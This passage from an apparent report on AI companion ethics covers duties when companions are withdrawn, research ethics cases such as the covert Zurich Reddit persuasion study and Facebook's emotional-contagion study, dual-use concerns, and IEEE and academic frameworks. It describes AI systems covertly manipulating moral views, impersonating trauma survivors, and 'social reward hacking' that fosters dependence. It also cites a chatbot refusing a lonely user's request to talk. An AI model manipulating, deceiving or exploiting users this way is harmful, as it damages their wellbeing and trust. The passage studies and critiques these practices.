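The study probably overstates the typical reaction. Apart from service closures and cases where users lost their companion altogether, Do and colleagues included only changes that users were already known to have reacted badly to. People who post in a companion's forum are also likely to be more attached than most users, and upset people may post more. The researchers measured what communities wrote, so the results don't show how many individuals became ill, but they do make it hard to dismiss the distress as a handful of anecdotes.

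Grief also isn't proof of dependence, since people grieve for parents and pets without having been harmed by them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who played a prince in an AI story, protected by a female knight. He noticed that he was spending more and more time in the story, uninstalled the app for his family's sake and felt broken afterwards. He was attached, and the app had perhaps begun to damage his life, but he could still give it up. In their analysis of posts from five Reddit communities, people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than people whose companion the company had changed or removed.

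### What providers owe people who are already attached

A therapist who closes her practice owes her patients notice and help finding someone else, because she has invited them to rely on her, has charged them for it and knows that leaving suddenly could hurt them. A barista who changes jobs has no such duty to his regulars, however much they enjoyed talking to him. The therapist's three reasons all apply to a company that sells a companion "who cares". A company that makes a general assistant may not have invited people to rely on it, but after the protests over GPT-4o, it can hardly claim not to know that withdrawing a model suddenly could hurt them.

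A company doesn't have to keep every companion running forever, but it owes users a decent ending. Models become outdated, companies run out of money, and some systems are dangerous. Safety or regulation was the reason for half of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied, and a company that promised never to change a companion would be unable to fix it.

The company should first warn users. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people in advance that an AI interaction would end reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached. The company should also say plainly whether the change is permanent, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought they could reverse a change got stuck trying to repair their companion. The warning may have to be short when a chatbot is encouraging self-harm, but a planned upgrade or a new age limit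 seldom needs to take effect immediately.

Practical help is more debatable. Letting people download their conversations respects that the words are partly theirs, but it also lets them rebuild the companion on another service, as some Soulmate users tried to do, or reread the messages for months. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that mementos can keep people dwelling on the loss, and they prefer designs that lead people back towards human relationships. Adults should probably get their records anyway, because a company that has just ended the relationship is badly placed to decide how they should mourn it.

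The hardest case is a dependent user, because continued access prolongs the damage and sudden removal may cause a crisis. Character.AI faced this when, under legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, it decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day and then ended their access, which was better than stopping without notice. Some users still described the loss as "absolute hell". Gradual reduction works best if a person is available to help throughout, and a company can't provide that help through a pop-up message.

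Governments share the responsibility when they order the change. In the opinion article *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) calls on policymakers to support people who seek comfort as well as restrict what they use. A government that closes a service lonely people rely on should consider where they will go instead.

Before they have customers, companies also need to plan how they would end the service. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, shut down abruptly after a funding round collapsed, leaving families to deal with the emotional and technical consequences. A failing company has little money or staff to handle a shutdown carefully. Companies could write the notice, build the download tool and set aside the money at launch, when doing so costs little compared with building the companion.

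## The ethics of researching emotional and social abilities

To learn whether a chatbot manipulates people or makes them attached, researchers usually have to test it on people. Most recruit volunteers who know they are in a study, but the subjects of two notorious experiments did not know. Facebook altered the emotional tone of people's news feeds in 2012, and a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments under false identities on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Even when subjects consent, the findings may help a fraudster deceive people as well as help a therapist comfort them. AI laws mostly leave these questions to ethics committees, which never review many company studies.

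### Consent when the truth would spoil the experiment

An institutional review board or similar committee normally weighs the risks of a study on people before it begins. Trott explains in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that researchers generally have to show the board how they will tell participants about the study's purpose, design and risks, and how they will then get participants' consent. American boards base their reviews on the Belmont Report of 1979, under which researchers should respect people's choices, limit harm and share the burdens of research fairly.

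Full disclosure can ruin a study of influence. If researchers warn a participant that a chatbot will try to make her feel guilty, they learn only how she reacts to guilt she expects. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who note that researchers sometimes tell participants at first that a fake-news study is about news consumption in general. Murphy and Greene accept this, but say that people should still know they are taking part in research and agree to the use of their data.

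Hiding a study's purpose from participants is much easier to defend than studying people without their knowledge, because people who have agreed to take part expect a few surprises and can leave. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave informed consent but did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute had approved this design.

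After a study, researchers should explain what they concealed, correct any false beliefs they caused and let participants withdraw their data. This *debriefing* can't fully undo a deception. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often keep a belief after learning that the experimenter made up the evidence for it. Participants also need a way to stop if they become distressed, and they shouldn't lose much by stopping. A large bonus for finishing, like the $80 that Zhao and colleagues paid for two weeks without AI, makes it harder to leave.

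### Attachment trials, manipulation tests and chat logs

In an attachment trial, researchers give people a warm chatbot for weeks and measure whether they miss it. They can tell volunteers most of this in advance, including that some people feel sad when the study ends. But people consent before they become attached, and by the third week the people who most need to stop may be the most reluctant to. Researchers should ask for consent again partway through, and decide before the trial starts how much distress or use will lead them to step in.

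Researchers can also estimate how many people a study may affect. Kirk and colleagues found that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, or about 43 in every 1,000. That is a good reason to check on participants some weeks after they lose access to the chatbot. Excluding lonely or depressed volunteers protects them, but researchers then learn the least about the people most likely to rely on a companion. It seems better to start with people at low risk and include others later, with a clinician available.

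In a manipulation test, a participant may lose money or come away believing something false. Invented products and small bonuses limit the financial risk. False beliefs are harder to control because a chatbot's replies aren't scripted. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which three separate bodies reviewed, the most persuasive setup made around six false claims per conversation about real political issues. The claims differed for each participant, so a standard debriefing text can't correct them. Researchers could have a second model check each transcript and then send each participant corrections.

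Studies that change participants' moral views may need similar care. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral coach while secretly steering each person's rating of an immoral event towards the other end of the scale. If the changes last, researchers should check whether a debriefing reverses them.

People whose intimate chat logs are analysed are research participants, which is easy to forget because the analysis involves no deception and often no contact with them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned ethics review or a related term. It also describes researchers who had reported ethical approval but retracted their paper because it had distressed the community it was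 about. The case for asking permission is stronger for chatbot conversations than for public posts, because someone confiding in a chatbot expects no audience.

Researchers can have software classify the messages so that nobody reads them, as Phang and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. This spares users some embarrassment, but if the software labels a conversation "lonely", researchers have still inferred a feeling the user never chose to share with them. The user's consent also doesn't cover the people she mentions. Maya's log mentions her manager, and his colleagues might recognise him even if his name were removed.

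It is better for people to choose which conversations they donate and delete any passages they don't want to share. Donors should know that they can't withdraw a log once researchers have published it. They should also know what will happen if a log reveals a plan for suicide, because researchers who have removed every identifying detail can't send help.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

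From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook tested whether emotions spread through its News Feed, which shows people a selection of their friends' posts. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), involved 689,003 people. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Facebook then left out some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. Each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the person's user ID. Two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

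The researchers counted emotional words in what participants then wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Showing people fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. No change was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that emotions are contagious, but a word count can't show whether people felt worse or only matched their friends' tone.

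According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, most of the outrage was about participants having agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's usual terms and the lack of meaningful outside review. The study's paper stated that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent. It did not, because people can't decide whether to join an experiment they don't know about. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) lists a Forbes article whose headline says that Facebook did not get permission for "research" on users until four months after the experiment.

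The failure of review is more instructive. Two of the three authors, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, were at Cornell University during the study. Cornell's board decided that its rules for research on people didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In a statement quoted in Marketing Mag's *Head researcher apologises for controversial Facebook experiment*, Cornell said that Hancock had access only to results. Yet the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, the paper's editor at the journal *PNAS*, told The Atlantic that the researchers' letter described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research. That description doesn't fit people who helped design the experiment that produced the data.

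Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, defended it in a post reproduced in *Facebook's Mood Study* (Smith, 2014), a message to the nettime mailing list. His team had wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. He pointed out that posts left out of participants' feeds stayed visible on friends' own pages, and that participants wrote only about one fewer emotional word per thousand. He apologised for how the paper described the research and for any anxiety it caused, and conceded that the benefits might not have justified that anxiety.

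The tiny average effect counts in Kramer's favour, but it doesn't rule out harm to a few people. Each group had about 155,000 members, and the paper describes no screening for depression. If one in 10,000 of those who saw fewer happy posts was already depressed and felt worse as a result, about 15 people were harmed with almost no change in the average.

Ethicists disagreed about the Facebook study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* lists Michelle Meyer among those who found it acceptable and wanted more like it, and Recuber among its opponents. Defenders could point out that Facebook filters every feed anyway and constantly tests new filters. Meyer warned in a *Nature* headline that misjudgements would drive such trials underground. Her warning is a fair objection to punishing only the tests that companies publish, but it is also a reason to look harder at the ones they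 keep secret. US rules let a review board waive consent for some low-risk studies that would otherwise be impracticable, with an explanation afterwards where appropriate. Facebook could easily have done better by asking such a board for a waiver and then messaging every participant to explain the study.

*PNAS* did not retract the paper. Its editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US policy on research with people, but was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The Laboratorium's list of coverage includes reports of British and Irish inquiries, a privacy group's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, and Facebook's October 2014 announcement of a new research policy.

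### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used the forum to test how well AI persuades people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked one, and one of 34 accounts posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. Others came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. The researchers posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

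The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The team said that it had manually reviewed every comment for harm, so someone presumably read the invented account of rape and approved it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for profiling users, in which the team told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none of them had.

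A University of Zurich committee received an application for four studies in April 2024 and called the one on Reddit "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported that the researchers broke the forum's rules and later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers.

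Researchers who secretly posted AI-generated comments on a Reddit forum told its moderators in March 2025, after they had finished the study. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In a comment quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also called the study low-risk because malicious actors could already use the same abilities at scale. Besides, people on this forum ask others to change their minds.

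The forum's members do ask for this, but they ask other people, under rules that ban undisclosed bots. The argument about feasibility is better, because a label on each comment would have changed how people reacted, and the moderators' preferred example, an OpenAI test on a downloaded copy of the forum, can't show how people behave in a live debate. But the researchers could have asked members to sign up for a few months in which some replies might come from an AI, without saying which. The volunteers might have been unusual, and the moderators might have said no. The moderators say they would have refused the study as it was run, but that doesn't excuse the researchers for not asking, since the point of asking is to let people refuse.

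Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they were debating people. Individual consent forms don't address that kind of harm, because it also affects members who never received an AI reply. A statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* also identifies harm to the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated and to other researchers, who depend on public trust.

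The moderators complained to the university and told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. The university's ethics commission said the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and suppressing publication disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The commission promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

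Covert experiments on Reddit have continued. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts, some of them posing as human, gave users awards without anyone's consent. Giving an award is far less intrusive than inventing a trauma, but the researchers planned to debrief people with a single public post when the study came out, because they thought users would be unlikely to remember the interaction. Most participants will probably never see that post, and the researchers could have sent them a link to it by private message. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* argues for involving communities, which would at least give them some say beforehand.

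### Safeguards in two company studies

Companies can test emotional abilities on people who have signed up. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their model a covert goal, as the Zurich team did, but recruited participants through paid crowd-work platforms. They kept the stakes low because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. Lubrano and colleagues at the companies Pareto and Thoughtful had to manage a different risk when they built AttuneBench, because their participants discussed sensitive subjects with a chatbot.

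| | DeepMind manipulation study | AttuneBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 10,101 | 11 |
| Main risk | Misleading people about policy, money or health | Distress, and exposure of private details |
| Who reviewed the plan | A company board chaired by independent academics | The research team |
| Protection during the study | Low stakes | A new topic on request, a contact person, the right to withdraw |
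| Protection afterwards | Video, written explanation and compulsory quiz | Manual removal of identifying details |

The quiz is a good idea because paid online participants have an incentive to click past an explanation. It checks whether they understood the deception, but not whether their opinions returned to what they were before the study. Changing the topic suits AttuneBench better because it lets participants avoid a painful conversation without leaving the study.

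AttuneBench's review is the weaker of the two. The team reviewed its own plan against the Belmont principles, and people who want a study to go ahead are poorly placed to notice its flaws. Five of the 11 participants had a mental health or neurodevelopmental diagnosis, so an outside clinician's opinion would have been useful. The team also released all 200 conversations. With so few participants, someone who knows one of them might recognise that person despite the redactions.

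An outside committee isn't enough either. Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj observe in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* that formal review focuses more on regulatory compliance than on ethics. The Zurich committee saw the ethical problem and gave sound advice, but it had no power to enforce that advice, and nobody resubmitted the plan when it changed.

### Should researchers build these abilities at all?

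Knowledge or a capability is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to detect loneliness in people's messages and predict which reply will move them. A crisis line could use it to notice a caller who is hiding despair, and a fraudster could use it to pick the right evening to ask for money. The case against such work has four premises:

1. Reading emotions well makes it easier to support people.
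2. It also makes it easier to exploit them.
3. Researchers can't control who uses an ability once they release it.
4. For some abilities, the likely harm from misuse outweighs the likely benefit.
5. So researchers should not build and release those abilities.

The first three premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the fourth, which has to be judged separately for each ability. For example, a model that understands why Maya is disappointed has many good uses, but there are very few for one trained to keep her talking after she says goodbye.

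Researchers are responsible for what their work adds to the emotional and social abilities that models would have without it. Any model that learns from enough human writing picks up a good deal about feelings, so one laboratory's restraint would do little to limit basic skills. But specialised training can add to these skills, as it did for the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and the Zurich team tried the same with its version of GPT-4o. The more specialised the training, the larger the addition is likely to be. The Zurich team also argued that its models' abilities were already easily accessible, but that doesn't justify experiments without consent.

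A second reply is that nobody can measure a danger without a model capable of it. If researchers tested only harmless models, regulators would learn about manipulation only after it had harmed people. This is a strong reason to test capable models, but a much weaker reason to create new ones. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, studied manipulation by giving instructions to Gemini 3 Pro, an existing model. Training a more persuasive model can still be worthwhile, because it shows what a determined company or government could achieve, but researchers can learn this without giving the model to anyone else.

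Developers may not be able to build helpful emotional skills without exploitative ones, because the same skill can serve both purposes. For example, predicting what someone wants to hear is useful to both a friend and a fraudster. AttuneBench gives some hope of separating the two, since the models that best recognised emotions were often not the ones that best predicted which reply a person wanted. But this shows only that the skills are distinct, and either could still be misused.

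Developers can more easily train a model not to exploit people than remove its ability to do so, but this training is fragile. In the DeepMind study, changing the instructions made the model much more manipulative, and anyone who can download a model can retrain it. Still, a few skills are worth favouring because they are hard to use against people, such as holding a boundary kindly or recognising that a user is suicidal. Learning when a particular person is easiest to pressure has little use except to pressure them. Researchers who need to study this ability should have a specific question about protecting people and should not share the model.

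### What to publish

Other scientists need a study's methods and data to check its results, but some of that material would also help someone repeat the manipulation. The paper on moral values includes its covert prompt in full. Akbulut and colleagues made their testing materials public, and Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and replication materials.

Withholding a prompt usually does little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wants a chatbot to influence people covertly can write similar instructions in minutes. It also keeps other scientists from knowing what the experiment tested. Withholding would prevent more misuse if the prompt worked unusually well because researchers had refined it over thousands of trials.

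Data needs more care, partly to protect the people in it. Messages that changed people's minds, matched to those people's personal traits, are also good training material for a manipulative model. Researchers can publish totals and let others analyse the conversations on a secure system.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training produces. Someone who has the weights of an unusually persuasive model can run it without repeating the research or following any company's rules, and nobody can take the weights back. Researchers can let trusted colleagues query such a model without sharing its weights.

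Whether to publish the results of unethical studies is a separate question. The r/changemyview moderators wanted the Zurich results to stay unpublished, so that researchers would have less to gain from intruding on communities. But if results are withheld, people bear the harm and nobody learns from it. The researchers eventually withdrew their paper, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the archive and found that 42.9% of the 1,532 comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history, and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience that no AI could have had. Releasing the comments without the paper seems a reasonable compromise, because the public learned what the accounts had done and the original team got no publication out of it.

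Jaidka and Ahmed considered their study exempt from ethics review because a machine had written the posts and they held no personal information about anyone. A brief review would still have been sensible, because the comments were replies to real people, some were tailored to inferred traits, and a reader may be able to trace a comment to the person it targeted.

### Why the law leaves research to ethics review

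Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts systems and models that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The exemptions have a practical purpose, because a ban on manipulative AI that also covered laboratories might stop anyone from finding out which products manipulate people. Under the Act's recitals, researchers should still follow recognised ethical standards, and data protection law continues to apply.

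The first exemption probably covers a boredom detector that a university builds purely for a study, even though selling it to schools for classroom use would be illegal. It less clearly covers experiments with commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not develop solely for research.

China's rules on AI companions cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude task-oriented uses such as customer service, education and scientific research, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). That wording clearly excludes an AI that helps a chemist read papers, but it may not exclude a trial that gives people an AI companion for a month, since the companion would offer sustained emotional interaction.

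Relying on ethics review works only if a review takes place. In the United States, the Common Rule mainly covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct, so Facebook didn't have to follow it. The same gap exists for companion apps. If a company gives half its app's users a clingier goodbye and counts how many stay, it has run much the same experiment as De Freitas's team at Harvard, but its users never signed up for a study and may never hear about it. The effect on them is the same whether the company calls this research or a product test. A company without its own review board can pay an independent one to review its plans, but often no rule requires it to.

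## Ethical frameworks and standards for researchers and developers

Researchers and companies can follow published ethical frameworks even when no rule requires them to seek review. Older frameworks deal mostly with emotion recognition, so they concentrate on accuracy, consent and data, while newer ones address the effects of talking to the same chatbot for months. Both kinds agree on many practices, such as deciding in advance what personal data will be used for and being open that a machine's care is simulated. They do not settle whether a comforting falsehood is ever acceptable, or how far a company should protect an adult who knows the risks. The main objection to relying on these frameworks is that compliance is voluntary.

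### Dividing the duties between developer and operator

In February 2020, one invited speaker at a large AI conference warned that affective computing could help authoritarian governments monitor their citizens' inner lives, while another called it crucial to building safe AI. Ong (2021) notes in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* that neither speaker worked in the field. Affective computing researchers had held their first town hall on problematic uses a few months earlier, at the field's ACII conference. General AI ethics guidelines offered them little guidance. Of 84 documents in an earlier review, 11 mentioned emotion recognition and four discussed it in detail.

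Ong separates the duties of the developer, who builds and trains a system, from those of the operator, who uses it on people. Otherwise each can blame the other. Suppose a hospital in Singapore buys a distress detector trained on white European adults, and it misreads elderly Chinese patients. The hospital can't retrain the software, and the developer has no incentive to test it on the hospital's patients. Ong would hold the hospital responsible for how it uses the software, and would have it demand proof of accuracy on its own patients before signing the contract. The developer would run the tests on data from the hospital.

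Developers owe the people whose emotions their systems read what Ong calls *provable beneficence*, meaning that the benefit to each person must outweigh the harm. "Provable" means that developers should support this with evidence as far as they can. A system that misreads people can't reliably benefit them, so developers should first establish that it is scientifically valid. They should also look for bias, test the system on new groups and disclose its limits. Ong recommends outside scientific review and having some engineers challenge the design while their colleagues are still working on it. Even advertisements should describe the people in the training data and what they were doing when the data was collected, so that buyers can see how far their own situation differs.

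Operators have a duty of *responsible stewardship* over the data and the decisions they base on it. They should decide what the data is for before collecting it. In Ong's example, a bank reads customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to judge whether they are creditworthy. The customers never agreed to the second use, and the data may not be valid for it. Operators should also check how the system is used after installation. A school might buy software to improve its lessons and then find that teachers are marking down pupils who look inattentive, including those with attention disorders.

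Read literally, the beneficence rule would forbid most software that rates job applicants' expressions, because such software mainly benefits the employer and gives rejected applicants nothing in return. Ong raises this case but leaves open how to weigh the applicant's risk against the employer's gain. The framework deliberately excludes AI that expresses emotion, so it covers what a companion app infers about its users but not the emotions the app expresses to them.

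### Asking the questions early enough

Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada wrote his *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2022) for people who are still deciding what to build. The sheet lists 50 considerations about the task, the data, the method, the evaluation, and the effects on privacy and social groups. He wants researchers to ask why they should automate a task before they work out how to do it.

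Some of these questions can change a project completely. A team that plans to detect sadness in social media posts has to decide whether it wants to detect what writers felt, what they meant to convey, or what readers perceive. If readers label the posts, the system learns only what readers perceive. The team should also ask whether it needs to know about individuals at all. A health agency that wants to know how a city is coping after a flood needs only averages, which are much less intrusive. But Mohammad's 50 considerations don't include a procedure for reaching a decision, so a team can think about all of them and still build something it shouldn't.

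ACII now requires authors to submit an ethical impact statement with their papers, discussing the risks of their work. Ong suggested in 2021 that conferences might do this. The requirement brings the subject to the attention of every author and reviewer, but authors submit the statement after they have collected the data and trained the model. They also want their paper accepted, which gives them a reason to describe mild risks and easy remedies. NeurIPS, a much larger machine learning conference, introduced a similar statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year.

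There is little direct evidence on whether ACII's statements change what researchers build, but there is some on ethics review that happens before a project starts. At Stanford University, researchers seeking funding from a major AI programme had to discuss their project's risks with an ethics panel before they could receive it, while they could still change their plans. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that the panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58% of the researchers who gave feedback felt it had influenced their project's design. These are self-reports, and they don't show that the designs improved.

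### From *Ethically Aligned Design* to a standard

IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards, produced *Ethically Aligned Design* through a broad project on the ethics of autonomous systems. The 2017 draft includes a chapter, *Affective Computing*, that covers topics Ong leaves out, including intimacy, nudging and synthetic emotions. The chapter's recommendations are the opinions of committee members and, according to a disclaimer, do not represent IEEE's position.

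Many of the committee's recommendations are specific. Designers should not build intimate systems in ways that isolate users from other people, and should publicly acknowledge that such systems can cause jealousy between human partners. A system that nudges people needs their explicit consent and should keep a log. Users should be able to tell a nudge towards healthy eating from one that serves a commercial purpose. Companies should not market AI as a person.

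The committee accepts deception by a system if it benefits the person deceived, an external authority approves the designer's reasons, and the user has opted in, knowing the context in which the system may deceive. Patients do something similar when they join a drug trial knowing that they may get a placebo. The opt-in condition is harder to apply to the committee's own examples. The committee suggests that deception might be necessary in caring for children or older people, but a small child or someone with advanced dementia may be unable to opt in.

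The committee also defines emotional manipulation as influence intended to seize control at the person's expense. Like other definitions based on intent, this one does not cover pleading that nobody planned.

A separate IEEE working group began drafting a formal standard in 2019. IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* describes how the group considered several moral starting points, including utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and human rights. Members also debated whether to organise the text by risks, by the people involved or by the stages of development. The IEEE P7014 Working Group's *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* states the group's aim of maximising human flourishing and protecting users from bias, abuse or exploitation.

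The result was IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014-2024. It covers the development, deployment and decommissioning of systems designed to emulate aspects of human empathy. Including decommissioning was farsighted, given how badly companies have handled the end of some AI companions. The standard's scope is broader than Ong's because it includes systems that simulate emotional states as well as those that identify them.

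### What IEEE 7014.1 recommends

On 12 February 2026, IEEE approved a more specialised document, the *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014.1-2026). It contains 29 recommendations for general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant, co-pilot or similar partner. IEEE defines a *recommended practice* as setting out what developers should do, whereas a standard contains requirements that a product must meet to conform.

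Andrew McStay, who chaired the working group, describes several of them in McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*. Developers should:

- explain to new users that the system has only weak empathy and feels nothing itself, and repeat this during long sessions;
- mark replies in the interface when they simulate support;
- look for early signs of dependency;
- steer distressed users towards human help.

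The Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, from the research group McStay belongs to, adds that developers should design for well-being instead of time spent on the app and back their claims with evidence. Its recommendations also cover sycophancy, crises, sexual interaction and "ghostbots", which imitate the dead. The University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public* (2026) says that, for children, developers should consider how well users of different ages understand the technology, and exclude erotic role play and other adult material where appropriate. Alexander Laffer, who contributed to the standard, would go further and make people wait a reasonable time after a death before creating a ghostbot.

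McStay thinks the central harm is that users confuse weak empathy with strong empathy, and so believe a system understands emotion as a person does. His own figures suggest that this is only part of the problem. In a 2025 survey of 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18, he and Vian Bakir found that 77% already knew that AI can't feel. Reminders could correct the belief of the remaining quarter or so, but would tell the others nothing new. In *Feeling Machines*, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) call transparency a necessary first step but point out that fully aware users still form deep attachments. The recommendations on exploitative design and human help will therefore probably do more good than the reminders, and they are also likely to cost companies more.

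About 70 people worked on the document. In a 2024 interview with IEEE, McStay conceded that the group reached some parts of the world better than others, because only very committed volunteers join calls in the middle of the night. This uneven reach matters for a text about empathy because cultures differ on how warm a stranger should be. The 2017 committee had noted that small talk seems friendly in some places and insincere in others.

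### Three accounts of a good relationship

Most research on AI alignment is about getting systems to do what people want. Hannah Rose Kirk and four co-authors argued in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that this is not enough when the system changes what people want. They call for *socioaffective alignment*, which means making sure that how an AI behaves in a relationship serves the user's lasting interests as the relationship changes the user.

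Suppose that in January a man rates an evening at his bridge club 7 out of 10 and an evening with a companion app 5. By June he rates the club 4 and the app 8. An app that keeps him at home in June gives him what he prefers and would do well on any measure of satisfaction, but the app helped create that preference. Kirk and her co-authors call it *social reward hacking* when an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's well-being.

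To judge such changes by a standard that doesn't shift with the user's preferences, they use a psychological theory that everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). On this view, the man's new preference is worrying if it leaves him with fewer people in his life. The theory can't show on its own that the app caused the change, because the bridge club may have become dull.

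*The Code That Binds Us* (Arianna Manzini and colleagues, 2024) sets out what makes a relationship between a person and an AI assistant appropriate. Three of the same researchers restate the account in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). The relationship should benefit the user, respect the user's autonomy, show appropriate care and support long-term flourishing. To respect autonomy, the AI should let users control how deep and intense the relationship becomes and avoid fostering excessive dependence. Care means attending to the user's needs over time. To support flourishing, the AI should complement human relationships, not replace them.

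These duties fall partly on the developer, because it is a third party to every such relationship and its goals may differ from the user's. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to be clear about how long a system will last, let people take their data elsewhere, and acknowledge a duty of care to users who invest emotionally in it. All four worked at Google or Google DeepMind, so these obligations would apply to their own employer.

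Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that what counts as good conduct depends on the role the AI plays. They describe four functions human relationships can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each kind of relationship combines these functions differently and has its own expectations. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the other way round.

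In their main example, a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests that she look for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it looks like a fault in a mental health app. The approach explains why no single level of warmth suits every product, but a chatbot's role doesn't determine the right response in every case. Even a maths tutor should give a crisis number to a user who says she is about to kill herself.

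Role-based norms are also hard to apply when a product has several roles. For example, a companion app offers the care of a friend but charges a monthly fee, which friends don't normally do. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered" because the provider shapes how the user and the AI interact.

### A companion with a long memory

Suppose a team wants to add long-term memory and affectionate speech to a companion app for lonely adults. The app would keep notes on whatever users say and tell them things like "I've missed you." One user, Walter, is a 74-year-old widower who chats every evening and plays bridge on Thursdays. With both features, the app might greet him on the anniversary of his wife's death with "I've been thinking about you and Ruth today."

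The team can't assume this will help him. In the trial Kirk led, warmth made people more attached, memory had little effect, and neither clearly reduced loneliness after a month. The table shows how each framework applies to the two features.

| Framework | Long-term memory | Affectionate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ong | Needs a fixed purpose, consent and a right to deletion | Outside its scope |
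| *Ethically Aligned Design* | Limit the amount and age of stored data | False claims only if they benefit Walter, he opts in and an outside authority approves |
| IEEE 7014.1 | Protect intimate data, including emotional signals | Never blur performed care with felt care |
| Socioaffective alignment | Check how it changes what Walter wants | Check whether it replaces his connections with people |
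| Appropriate relationships | Use it to attend to his needs over time | Let him control how intense it becomes |
| Relational norms | Suits a friend more than a shop assistant | Suits a friend or partner more than a carer |

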